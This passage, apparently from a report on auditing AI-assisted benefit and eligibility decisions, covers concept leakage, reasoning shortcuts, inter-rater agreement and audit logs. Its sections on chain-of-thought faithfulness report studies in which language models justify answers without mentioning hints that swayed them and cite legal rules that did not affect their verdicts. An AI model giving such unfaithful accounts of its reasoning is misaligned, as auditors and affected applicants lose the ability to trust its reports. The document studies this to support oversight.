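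A score can also contain judgments that people made long before the model ran. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of breaking the benefit rules. A high score could lead to an investigation, in which officials might question the recipient about their finances and home life. The score did not itself stop the benefit.

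In 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* published an analysis of the model, based on code and data the city had given them. Many of the model's 315 inputs were facts such as age, but others came from caseworkers' impressions, including how well a person could convince and influence others. For some written comments, the system kept only whether a caseworker had made one, so a remark that someone looked well cared for and a remark that they looked neglected could both be recorded as a 1.

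An audit trail could store all 315 values and still mislead readers about the evidence. Someone checking the 1 against the city's database would find a match, but would have to read the original comment to learn what the caseworker had thought. The clinical scores discussed earlier at least label the doctor's opinion as an opinion, whereas this model combined caseworkers' impressions with hundreds of other inputs into a single number.

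Such impressions may be worth using because an experienced caseworker may notice something relevant that the forms don't cover, and a model trained on many past cases could give it less weight than a suspicious official would. But this works only if the coding preserves what the caseworker noticed and past investigations are a fair guide to who breaks the rules. If officials had investigated some groups more often, the model would have learned partly from that choice. Rotterdam's court of audit warned in 2021 that the system could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it that year.

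### When producing the score is the decision

A company that sells scores can say that its customers make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this defence in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21, December 2023). A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. It gave her the score and a general account of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

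The dispute concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. With some exceptions, the article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank decided what to do with it.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could escape the rules on automated decisions and the bank usually could not explain how SCHUFA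 had reached the score.

The judgment does not ban credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law validly authorised such decisions, though it expressed serious doubts. The Court also did not say how often a customer must follow a score before that customer "draws strongly" on it.

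Suppose the home-care council were in the EU and bought a frailty score from a company, with a rule that condition B is met at 60 or above. The case concerned contracts, so a court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning to public benefits. But if the council refused nearly everyone who scored below 60, the company would struggle to argue that it had only supplied information. If caseworkers instead read the letters of everyone below 60 and often found that B was met, the company's argument would be much stronger. The written rule could be the same in both situations, so a court would need to know how often caseworkers departed from the score.

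## Whether the recorded reasons match what the model did

A rule engine guarantees that reversing a pivotal recorded finding, such as "B: false" in the home-care case, reverses the decision. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which describes a system for matching patients to clinical trials, calls this property self-faithfulness. If the system rejects a patient because her cancer is not stage IV, as the trial requires, it must accept her if her cancer reaches stage IV and nothing else changes.

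The model might have based "B: false" on the doctor's sentence about bad days, the letter's cheerful tone or the applicant's address, and the engine would have behaved the same way in each case.

It can also be unclear which condition counts as the reason. If B and C are both false, reversing only one leaves the refusal in place, so neither is pivotal by itself, though a refusal letter should probably mention both. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines such choices in the notices that US lenders send to people they turn down, using a procedure proposed by researchers at Wells Fargo. It argues that anyone testing whether an explanation is faithful must first choose what to compare the case with and how to combine the results. The disclosure rules and the purpose of the notice can help justify those choices.

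### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Some researchers build the reasons into the network itself. A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two steps:

$$x \rightarrow c \rightarrow y$$

Here $x$ is the input, $c$ is a list of named concepts, and $y$ is the prediction. The second step uses only $c$. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) applied this design to grading arthritis in knee X-rays and identifying birds in photographs. For each bird, the model scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, then used the scores to name the species. A person can correct an attribute the model got wrong, and the model then recalculates its prediction.

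The home-care pipeline has the same structure as a bottleneck model, with A, B and C as the concepts. The main difference is that an official wrote the council's second step, whereas a bottleneck model usually learns its second step from examples.

### How a score can carry more than its name

A concept stored as a graded score can reveal things that its name does not mention. Suppose the council replaced its rule with a second network trained on old decisions:

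1. The first network scores "needs substantial help" from 0 to 1. Among people with the same substantial needs, it gives tenants about 0.95 and homeowners about 0.70.
2. Anyone checking this concept would count both scores as correct, because both are above 0.5.
3. In the old decisions, assessors approved tenants more readily than homeowners.
4. The second network therefore learns to approve applicants who score above 0.8.

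The log would then record a homeowner's low score for needing help as the reason she was refused, when the network had actually separated owners from tenants. Researchers call this leakage. If the first network had passed on only "true" for both groups, the second could not have told them apart.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage using images of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. One network scored each image on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so the concepts should not have helped to tell odd from even. A second network, given only these two scores, still classified 69% of the digits correctly as odd or even, where guessing would give 50%.

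The first network had finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so it had not learned to encode the answer covertly in its scores. Those scores depended on how far each image was from counting as a 4 or a 5, and that distance reflected the digit's general shape.

Leakage gets worse if the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, the right answer was "yes" when at least two of three independent numbers were positive. Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model concepts for only two of the numbers and trained both steps together. The model scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875. The model did better because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third number.

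*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could harm a patient. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode information about spread in the tumour score. A doctor who corrects that score would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the model uses.

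### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the model's score for a concept, $\hat{c}_i$, with the concept's true value, $c_i$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

$I$ is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. The measure is above zero if the score predicts the answer better than the concept's true value could. A companion measure tests whether the scores reveal too much about one another.

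Ordinary accuracy measures can miss this problem. In one test on images of simple shapes, two models identified nearly every concept and answer correctly. The researchers then replaced the models' concept scores with the true values. One model was as accurate as a predictor trained on true values, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate because it had come to depend on other information in its scores, which is called leakage. The two models' training differed only in that the second model's put less weight on getting the concepts right. Increasing that weight reduced leakage in models with graded scores but did not eliminate it.

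A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the first measure for four designs, each trained once:

| Design | Leakage about the answer |
|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 |
| Concepts stored as lists of numbers | 0.0982 |
| Concepts stored as probability distributions | 0.1084 |
| Energy-based model | 0.0017 |

The energy-based model's concepts leak the least, almost nothing, because the model predicts the answer directly from the image instead of from those concepts. An auditor would therefore have to check that the model uses the listed concepts, as well as measure what other information those concepts contain.

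The simplest remedy is to pass on only yes or no, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes in its account of earlier work. Parisini and colleagues treat such models as free of leakage by construction if the two steps are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about an image. The home-care pipeline can leak little information this way, because it has only three conditions and its rule was not learned from data.

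### Whether some leakage is acceptable

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model that uses nothing else will often be inaccurate. In a bird task with only 22 attributes, a model without leakage named the species correctly 48% of the time, while a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers reached 73% and identified the attributes about equally well.

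The larger model also responded properly to corrections, because its training penalised errors that remained after the true attributes were entered. For each species, its five most important inputs included an average of 4.3 of the five most important to the model without leakage, compared with 2.0 when the larger model was trained without the penalty. Two copies of the model without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model.

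That is convincing for birds, where any clue to the species helps. But a benefits rule limits the grounds on which the council may refuse someone. If unnamed information improved the match with past decisions, past assessors may have used grounds the rule does not allow. The result could still be a useful warning. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that when graded scores predict much better than yes-or-no answers, experts should check whether the list of concepts is missing something.

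### Right actions from wrong concepts

Even with a fixed rule and no leakage through scores, a network can attach the wrong meaning to a concept. The standard example comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). A self-driving car has a network that looks at the road and a rule that tells it to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light:

$$\text{stop} = \text{pedestrian} \lor \text{red light}$$

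Developers often train such a system only on the correct action, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light is expensive. Suppose the network learns to report "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian or a red light. It will still stop every time it should, so more examples of the same kind will not correct the error. But if the same network is installed in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian.

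| On the road | Network reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | red light | stops, correct | goes, correct |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops, correct | goes, **wrong** |
| Both | red light | stops, correct | goes, **wrong** |
| Neither | neither | goes, correct | goes, correct |

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives accurate answers that obey the rules but misidentifies the concepts. Even before anyone built the ambulance, the car's log would wrongly record a red light as the reason for stopping on a street with a pedestrian and no traffic lights.

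### When theory excludes shortcuts

Shortcuts are possible because different facts can lead to the same outcome. If the training examples cover every combination of facts and the network can learn any mapping between them, the number of possible shortcuts is

$$\prod_y M_y^{M_y} - 1$$

where $M_y$ is the number of combinations that lead to outcome $y$. The formula counts the ways to swap combinations without changing any outcome, then subtracts the correct reading.

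In the home-care rule, one combination of A, B and C leads to payment and seven lead to refusal. A network trained only on "paid" and "refused" would therefore have $1^1 \times 7^7 - 1 = 823{,}542$ possible shortcuts. Taking the applicant's age directly from the form would reduce the number to 6,911. If the training examples also gave the correct finding for each condition, there would be no shortcuts, because each combination would have its own label.

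Marconato and colleagues set out conditions under which a system trained only on outcomes must learn the right concepts:

- The input settles the value of every concept, and those values settle the outcome.
- The count of shortcuts is zero, given the rule, the training examples and the kinds of mapping the network can learn.
- The network cannot do equally well by hedging between combinations that lead to different outcomes.
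- The network fits the outcomes as well as possible, with unlimited data.

The number of wrong readings that fit the training labels can sometimes reach zero without labels for the concepts. Suppose the same network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, one at a time. If the training label is their sum, only the correct reading fits. If the label only shows whether the digits differ, the network could read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still predict every label correctly.

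The first condition assumes that each case has one correct value for the network to recover. This is a problem for "substantial help", because careful readers of the doctor's letter may disagree on that value. The theory can rule out confusing help with age, but it doesn't specify where "substantial" begins.

If some shortcuts remain, developers can at least find out which concepts they affect. One method trains five to ten networks and encourages them to solve the task with different concepts. In the driving example, the networks would agree about green lights but disagree about pedestrians and red lights, so an auditor would know which entries to distrust.

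A language model prompted with condition B didn't learn the meaning of "help" from the council's refusals, so this theory doesn't directly apply to it. Marconato and colleagues expect broad training to prevent some confusions, but they cite evidence that language models can invent poorly grounded concepts and still reach the right answer. It is still an open question whether these models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. A council would have more reason to worry about such shortcuts if it fine-tuned a model only on its past payments and refusals.

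### Planted hints and written reasons

Many logs also store a written explanation. Models trained to reason write text called a chain of thought before they answer, and an auditor might take this text as an account of how the model reached its finding.

Researchers test whether a model's recorded reasons match what it did by asking it the same question twice, first without a hint and then with one. In the home-care case, the hint might be a note that an earlier assessor found B false. If the model's answer changes from "true" to "false", the note probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the note.

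According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could justify an answer without mentioning the cue that had swayed it. The same paper reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, models trained to reason acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) quotes a rate of 39% from that study for DeepSeek R1, so the lower figure can't be assumed to hold for every model or average.

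*Lie to Me* also reports its own tests, with much higher results that varied with the automated marker used. One marker counted an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of cases and another in 82.6%. For sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, the two differed by 43 percentage points. An office that bought a model because of its "faithfulness score" would need to know how the supplier decided what counted as an acknowledgement.

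*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) gave 15 models cues about what a user would prefer, either in the user's message or in a result returned by a software tool. With the default instructions, every model was less likely to state that it was following the preference when the same wording came from the tool instead of the user. Models also disclosed implied preferences less often than explicit ones.

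The result may not apply to benefits cases, since those cues were preferences and a doctor's letter is evidence. But a pipeline receives much of its material through software, and a remark in an old file that the applicant "tends to exaggerate" would be an implied cue of the kind that models disclosed least.

### Evidence that written reasoning is informative

A model may have to write out its working if a task is too hard to do silently. For instance, if a hint hides the answer in a sum, the model has to do the sum to follow the hint, and a reader can then see that it used the hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind on eleven models and added four more types of hint, including deductive puzzles.

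The models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it silently. They rarely followed a hint without mentioning it, at any level of difficulty. This is good evidence that models don't routinely conceal what they are doing, at least when nobody instructs them to.

The newer finding is compatible with the older low rates because the hints were different. Decoding a puzzle gives the model something to write about, whereas an earlier assessor's opinion can tip a close judgment without any calculation. Deciding whether two bad days a week are "substantial" is more like the second case. A written reason for B is still worth storing because it may show that the model misread the letter or relied on something irrelevant. A reason that mentions nothing improper is weaker evidence that nothing improper influenced the model's finding on B.

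### Naming a rule without depending on it

An explanation that cites the right regulation looks especially trustworthy. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested whether a model's verdict depends on the rule it cites. The study used seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each instructed to name the legal authority it relied on.

For human rights cases, the researchers kept the facts the same and changed which article of the European Convention on Human Rights the question asked about. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters. A model should find a violation of Article 8 (private life) but probably not of Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment).

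The models named the correct authority in 67–100% of their answers across four sets of tasks. Their verdicts changed with the authority much less often:

| Task | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court topics | 30–77% |
| Clauses in confidentiality agreements | 43–50% |
| Choosing the holding of a US case after its cited precedent was renamed | 0–22% |

These figures overstate the problem, because an unchanged verdict is correct when the same facts violate both articles or neither. For the confidentiality agreements, Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 12 of 30 cases in which the two correct answers differed. The models should have changed their verdicts in all 12, but did so in 50–67% of them.

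Even this result doesn't isolate unfaithful reasoning. A model that gives the same answer to both questions when the correct answers differ must have got at least one wrong, perhaps through ordinary legal error. In the precedent test, the researchers replaced only the name of the case, so the surrounding text may still have contained everything the model needed. With about 30 cases per test, many of the differences between models could also be due to chance.

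The study gives a good reason not to treat a citation as proof that the cited rule affected the verdict. Rewording the human rights question without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of verdicts in the five models tested. Changing the article altered more, so the verdicts depended partly on the law. But the models named the authority almost automatically, whether or not it affected the verdict. In the home-care log, a reason that begins "Under the substantial help condition" may show only that the prompt contained those words.

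### What researchers can see inside the model

Sadhu and colleagues also tried to observe when the models settled on an answer. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, they converted these numbers into probabilities for the possible answers, such as "yes" and "no". They counted the model as committed from the first sentence after which the leading answer stayed the same, provided it was at least 1.5 times as strong as the runner-up.

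In the human rights test, the researchers found no model that committed to a conclusion before naming the article. However, they could not have detected an earlier commitment, because the models nearly always named the article in their first sentence, as instructed, and the first reading was taken only when a sentence ended. In 20–70% of answers, depending on the model, the reasoning named the article again at or after the point of commitment. A model can use a rule without repeating its name, so this doesn't show whether the article affected the conclusion.

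The same method could show whether "B: false" was already the leading answer before the reasoning mentioned the applicant's bad days. If so, that part of the explanation probably came too late to affect the finding. But the model might have taken the bad days into account when it first read the letter, and the readings would not show which of the doctor's words had influenced it. The readings can also differ from what the model writes. Sadhu and colleagues cite a study of nine models in which the internal answer matched the written one at only 61.9% of steps.

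A more direct test would be to alter the part of the hidden state that represents the cited rule, partway through the reasoning, and see whether the verdict changes. Sadhu and colleagues recommend this test but did not run it. Either method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a council that rents a commercial model over the internet would not normally have.

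## Auditing a pipeline condition by condition

A council that rents its model cannot look inside it, but it can give the same documents to another reader and compare the findings. An audit built on this idea has seven steps:

1. List every condition, and who or what decides it.
2. Mark whether a record, a measurement or a judgment settles each one.
3. Find the cases in which each condition is pivotal.
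4. Have people and other models read the cases again without seeing the first findings.
5. Change wording that should not matter, then facts that should.
6. Compare error rates across groups of applicants.
7. Report the results for each condition separately.

Guo and colleagues point out that governance standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 check whether an organisation has processes for managing risk, not whether its system's decisions are correct. A council could meet such a standard without taking any of these steps.

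### Replaying and re-reading

Replaying the home-care case produces a refusal even if the model misread the doctor's letter. The replay is still worth running because it would reveal whether someone had changed the rule's code or edited the outcome.

Ojewale and colleagues describe a different kind of replay, which tests the log itself. The software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each entry and the hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits or deletes an entry, the hashes no longer match, but an unaltered entry passes even if its finding is wrong.

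| Check | Starts from | Can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculate the hashes | stored log | altered or deleted entries |
| Replay the rules | stored findings | changed code, edited outcomes |
| Ask the same model again | documents and prompt | unstable findings |
| Use another reader | documents and regulations | findings that others would not make |

The third check is easy to get wrong. Handschuh and colleagues reuse stored answers until someone asks for a refresh, so an auditor who forgot to ask would get "B: false" every time and might conclude that the model was perfectly stable.

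### Sorting the conditions

For the home-care allowance, the first two steps produce a short table.

| Condition | Decided by | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| A: aged 65 or over | software, from the date of birth | record |
| B: needs substantial help | model, from the letter and visit report | judgment |
| C: nobody at home able to help | model, from the form and visit report | record (who lives there) and judgment (who is "able") |

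Unlike the troponin test in the HEART score, none of these is a measurement. An auditor can check a record against its source and check a measurement by testing the instrument, but needs a second reader to check a judgment. The list should also include choices made outside the conditions, such as which documents the model receives, what happens to an "unclear" answer, and who set any threshold.

### How many outcomes depend on the reading

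B is pivotal only when A and C are both true, because otherwise the council refuses the applicant whatever the finding on B. Suppose the council has 1,000 past cases read again, and the second reading reverses B in 80 of them. In 32 of the 80, A or C was false, so the refusal stands. In the other 48, the outcome changes:

$$\frac{48}{1000} = 4.8\%$$

So 4.8% of outcomes depend on which reading the council used. This is not an error rate, since the second reader may have been wrong. If the 1,000 cases are a random sample, the figure for all the council's cases could plausibly be from about 3.5% to 6%.

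Suppose 30 of the 48 are refusals that would become payments, and 18 are payments that would become refusals. The number of people receiving the allowance would rise by only 12, so the council's budget would hardly change, even though 48 people would get a different decision.

This calculation holds the findings on A and C fixed, so it misses refusals that would become payments only if the second reading reversed the findings on two conditions. When the second reader judges every condition, the auditor should run the rules on the complete new set of findings, which takes only moments, and compare the outcomes.

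### How small errors add up

A longer list of conditions gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a rule has eight conditions and the model reads each one correctly 97% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it reads all eight correctly is

$$0.97^8 \approx 0.78$$

About 22% of cases would then contain at least one wrong finding. With three conditions, the figure would be about 9%.

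These errors do not affect everyone equally when the rule requires every condition to be true. An applicant who meets all eight is paid only if the model gets all eight right, so the council would wrongly refuse 22% of the people who qualify. An applicant who fails exactly one condition is wrongly paid only if the model misreads that condition and gets the other seven right, which happens about 2.4% of the time:

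$$0.03 \times 0.97^7 \approx 0.024$$

Real errors are rarely independent. A badly scanned letter might spoil several findings at once, so errors would be concentrated in fewer cases.

Systems that match patients to clinical trials have this problem because trials often have long lists of entry criteria. *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025) reports that requiring a match on every criterion often excludes many patients who may still be eligible. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* compared four ways of combining the findings of an earlier system, TrialGPT. The best one accepted a patient unless the model marked a criterion as failed, so a criterion with no clear finding did not count against the patient.

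A hospital can accept that leniency if staff check each patient again before enrolment. The council, however, cannot drop a condition to get better results, because its regulations require all three.

### Reading the cases again

A second reader who knows that the model found B false may be inclined to agree, so the council should hide the finding and the outcome from that reader. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes a careful version of this. Its researchers built pairs of cases in which an edit to one piece of evidence was meant to have a known effect on one condition. Three reviewers independently examined 400 of the pairs, seeing the rule and the evidence but not the expected answer, the models' judgments or one another's answers. They learned the edit's intended effect only after judging the condition. They then settled their disagreements by rereading the text, and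 recorded their reasons.

The reviewers also distinguished missing information from ambiguity. If a letter does not mention washing or dressing, condition B is unknown, and the council can ask the doctor. If a letter describes two bad days a week, B may be ambiguous even though no fact is missing. A second reader who can answer only "true" or "false" cannot report either kind of doubt.

Even in this design, the reviewers assumed that the labels on the unedited cases were correct. A council that wants to test its original findings has to let the second reader start from the documents.

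Other models can read far more cases than people can, but they may share a mistake, as the two agents in the Chinese drug case did. People should therefore read the cases where the models disagree and a random sample of those where they agree.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose the two readings of condition B compare as follows:

| | Second reading: met | Second reading: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
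| **First reading: met** | 560 | 30 | 590 |
| **First reading: not met** | 50 | 360 | 410 |
| **Total** | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

The readers agree on 920 cases, or 92%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If the first reader answered "met" at random 59% of the time and the second did so 61% of the time, they would agree on

$$0.59 \times 0.61 + 0.41 \times 0.39 \approx 0.52$$

of the cases. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the readers actually achieved:

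$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.83$$

Now suppose a condition is rarely met. Both readers find it met in 10 cases and not met in 910, and they again disagree on 80, split 30 and 50 as before. They still agree 92% of the time, but chance alone would produce about 90% agreement, so kappa falls to 0.16. The readers agree that most applicants don't meet the condition, but they rarely agree on which ones do.

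Kappa can also be low when models agree on nearly every case. *From API to Action*, which compared models from four companies on extracting data from clinical-trial records, found 99.3% agreement on whether a trial involved brain stimulation, but a kappa of only 0.50. On another question, every model that answered gave the same answer for every trial, so kappa was undefined. An auditor should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements along with kappa. Kappa also describes a whole sample, whereas the entropy measure discussed earlier can identify the individual cases on which a panel disagrees.

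Kappa depends heavily on which ratings are compared. *Science or advocacy?* used a model to classify the abstracts of health research papers. Kappa was 0.90 to 0.98 between repeated runs of the model, and 0.77 to 0.88 between the model and individual people. The first range measures only the model's consistency. The second may be too high, because the people could have looked at the model's answers before giving their own.

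*Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* reports much lower figures. Four models, all now old, judged how far flaws in a trial might have distorted its results. Their kappas against a human reference were between 0.06 and 0.13 on one version of the standard assessment, and none was clearly different from zero. Agreement on condition B could fall anywhere between these two examples, so a council can't estimate it from a published study of a different question.

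### Changing the wording, then the facts

To find out what influenced the model, the auditor can edit the documents, because rereading a case shows only that two readers differ. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested three systems on US consumers' complaints about financial companies. Two models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each of 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that suggested different ages, levels of education, social positions and places. The three systems then decided whether the company should do nothing, put something right without paying, or pay money.

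Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. The chance that at least one of a complaint's 36 versions would change the decision was higher, at 22.9% for GPT-5-mini.

A system that ignored the complaints would have looked perfectly stable, so Priest also changed facts that should affect the decision. One edit added a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. GPT-4o-mini awarded money 91.5 percentage points more often after the first edit than after the second. Across the three systems, these changes shifted decisions by 49 to 387 times the largest difference between groups of styles.

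Some of the rewrites accidentally changed facts. Two models from outside the tested systems checked a sample, and they found important changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites. They agreed on 84.5% of the rewrites, but their kappa was only 0.16, much as in the example of the rare condition. After Priest removed every rewrite that either model had flagged, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still differed at 94% of the earlier rate. Accidental changes of fact are therefore unlikely to explain most of the instability, although the estimate is imprecise.

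These systems decided whole complaints without a rule engine, so the percentages do not predict how stable condition B would be. But the council could use the same method. It could have the doctor's letter rewritten in a brisk style and a warm one, keeping the two bad days a week, and see whether the finding changes. It could then change the number of bad days to none and to seven. If the finding stayed the same for both, the model would probably not be using that part of the letter.

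One possible remedy is to rewrite every letter in one standard style before the model sees it. When Priest tried this, the gap between education levels in GPT-4o-mini's decisions shrank by 94%, and the gap between social positions shrank by 87%. But another system's age and education gaps reversed direction, and neither system's decisions became clearly more stable. Rewriting can also remove signs of distress, so Priest recommends keeping the original letter for the record and for human reviewers.

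### Comparing groups and conditions

The style gaps were small to begin with. Decisions were slightly more generous when the style suggested an older, college-educated or higher-status writer, but the share receiving money never differed by more than half a percentage point. A gap between groups is a net figure, so changes in opposite directions offset each other, as the 30 and 18 did in the home-care example. An auditor should report both the gap and how often individual outcomes change.

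To compare error rates, the auditor also needs a finding to treat as correct, such as the agreed answer of a blind panel. The auditor should calculate separate rates for wrong refusals and wrong payments, because a group could have more of one and fewer of the other. Rates for small groups are imprecise. If the second reading reverses B for 10 of 100 applicants who used an interpreter and 70 of the other 900, the rates are 10% and 7.8%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

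Averages across conditions can hide more than averages across people. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tested a pipeline that reads clinical notes for 28 kinds of social information, such as whether a patient has stable housing. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy on individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. If the council combined the results for A, B and C, near-perfect results on age could likewise hide poor results on substantial help.

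A high score on one condition can mislead too. *Smart Trial* (2025) tested models on finding trial participants through social media, and the models scored highest on criteria for which the right answer was usually "unknown". A model can score well on such a criterion even if it is bad at recognising the people who meet it. For each condition, the report should therefore give the number of cases, the share in which the condition was met, the table of agreements, and the number of outcomes that changed.

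### What the log needs to contain

An auditor can take these steps only if the log stores more than "B: false". The most important item is the evidence the model received, since a second reader given a fuller file would be answering a different question. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for clinical software, records the system's input, its proposal, the critique of that proposal and the action that followed. It also lists each piece of evidence with its source and strength. Handschuh and colleagues record the prompt, model and date on each receipt, and they distinguish four results: a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, an "unclear" judgment and an unknown fact. If a log recorded all four as "false", a network fault would look like a finding about the applicant.

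*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a single record that covers the model, the rules and any human intervention. The record has fields for the version of each input, each rule the software evaluated, the model's output and confidence, and alternative outputs. If a person overrides the system, the record must show the original result, the new one, who made the change and why.

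Under that last requirement, the record must identify a person if someone made or overrode the decision, but not if the model found B false and nobody intervened. The log described by Ojewale and colleagues helps fill this gap, because it records who approved a model or a change to its use, for what purpose and under what conditions. For the home-care refusal, the council should be able to find the official who approved the prompt for condition B, even if no official looked at the applicant's letter.

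Solozobov accepts that for the model's part of a decision, the record shows the inputs and outputs but not how the model got from one to the other. The alternative readings therefore have to come from the audit itself. The council can add them as new entries linked to the original, which leaves the first finding intact.

### Checking explanations against eligibility rules

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, audited the reasons that officials give for their decisions. They used appeals about CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance programme SNAP. Their method works whether a person, a model or a rule engine made the decision:

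1. A language model translates the eligibility regulations into logical rules and keeps the citation for each one.
2. The model translates the county's stated reason in the same way.
3. Software extracts the facts from the written decision on the appeal.
4. A solver checks whether the reason, the facts and the outcome can all be true under the rules. If they can't, it names a small set of rules that conflict.

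The researchers chose 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. The counties' real explanations all passed the check in every category except student status, where 90% passed. To test whether the solver could detect a bad explanation, they kept the reason and reversed the outcome, so a letter might approve someone because their income was too high. The solver caught these contradictions equally well.

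That is a fairly easy test, because a careful reader would also notice such a letter. It shows that the method can work, but not how often real letters contain unlawful reasons. Identifying the right regulation was harder. On a scale where 1 means naming exactly the expected provisions, scores ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

One case shows what the check leaves out. In 2020, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. It expected him to earn $728.11 a month at Target and receive $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the county's explanation consistent with the rules, and the county also won the appeal.

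But the regulations count income that a person can "reasonably anticipate", and the man testified at the hearing that his unemployment benefit might end that month. Without it, he would have been far below the limit. The county's forecast may have been sound when made, but the income total was partly a judgment about the future, and the solver received it as a fact. An auditor who saw the dollar amounts and marked income as "settled by a record" would have missed that judgment.

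Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their rules cannot fully capture open-textured standards, and that a failed check means the justification is inadequate, not that the decision was wrong. Nor does a passed check show that the decision was right. A letter refusing the applicant home care because she does not need substantial help would pass even if the model had misread what her doctor wrote, since the rule allows refusal on that ground. A letter that accepted that she met all three conditions but refused her because of her savings would fail.

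### Auditing rules instead of cases

When software learns its rules from past decisions, the rules may contain judgments that nobody has reviewed. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors. The researchers audited the 113 rules that the system applied to 21,574 kidneys, rather than reviewing the kidneys one at a time. They flagged some rules that reflected past rejections of kidneys with acute injury but otherwise good signs. Recent research suggested that rejecting such kidneys may no longer be justified. Replaying the flagged rules would have repeated those rejections.

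The saving in work is large, but the same language model selected the medical literature, wrote the criteria and carried out this audit. If its recommendations are sound, the system could still decide up to 81% of the kidneys automatically, but doctors would have to review the recommendations before anyone relied on that figure. The audit also did not check whether the facts entered for each kidney were right.

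### Costs and privacy

The audit mostly takes people's time. If a caseworker needs ten minutes per case, reading 1,000 cases takes about 167 hours. If A and C are both true in 600 of them, the caseworker could read only those, since reversing B alone cannot change the other outcomes. That would take 100 hours. This approach relies on the findings for A and C being correct, so the council should also check a few of the remaining cases.

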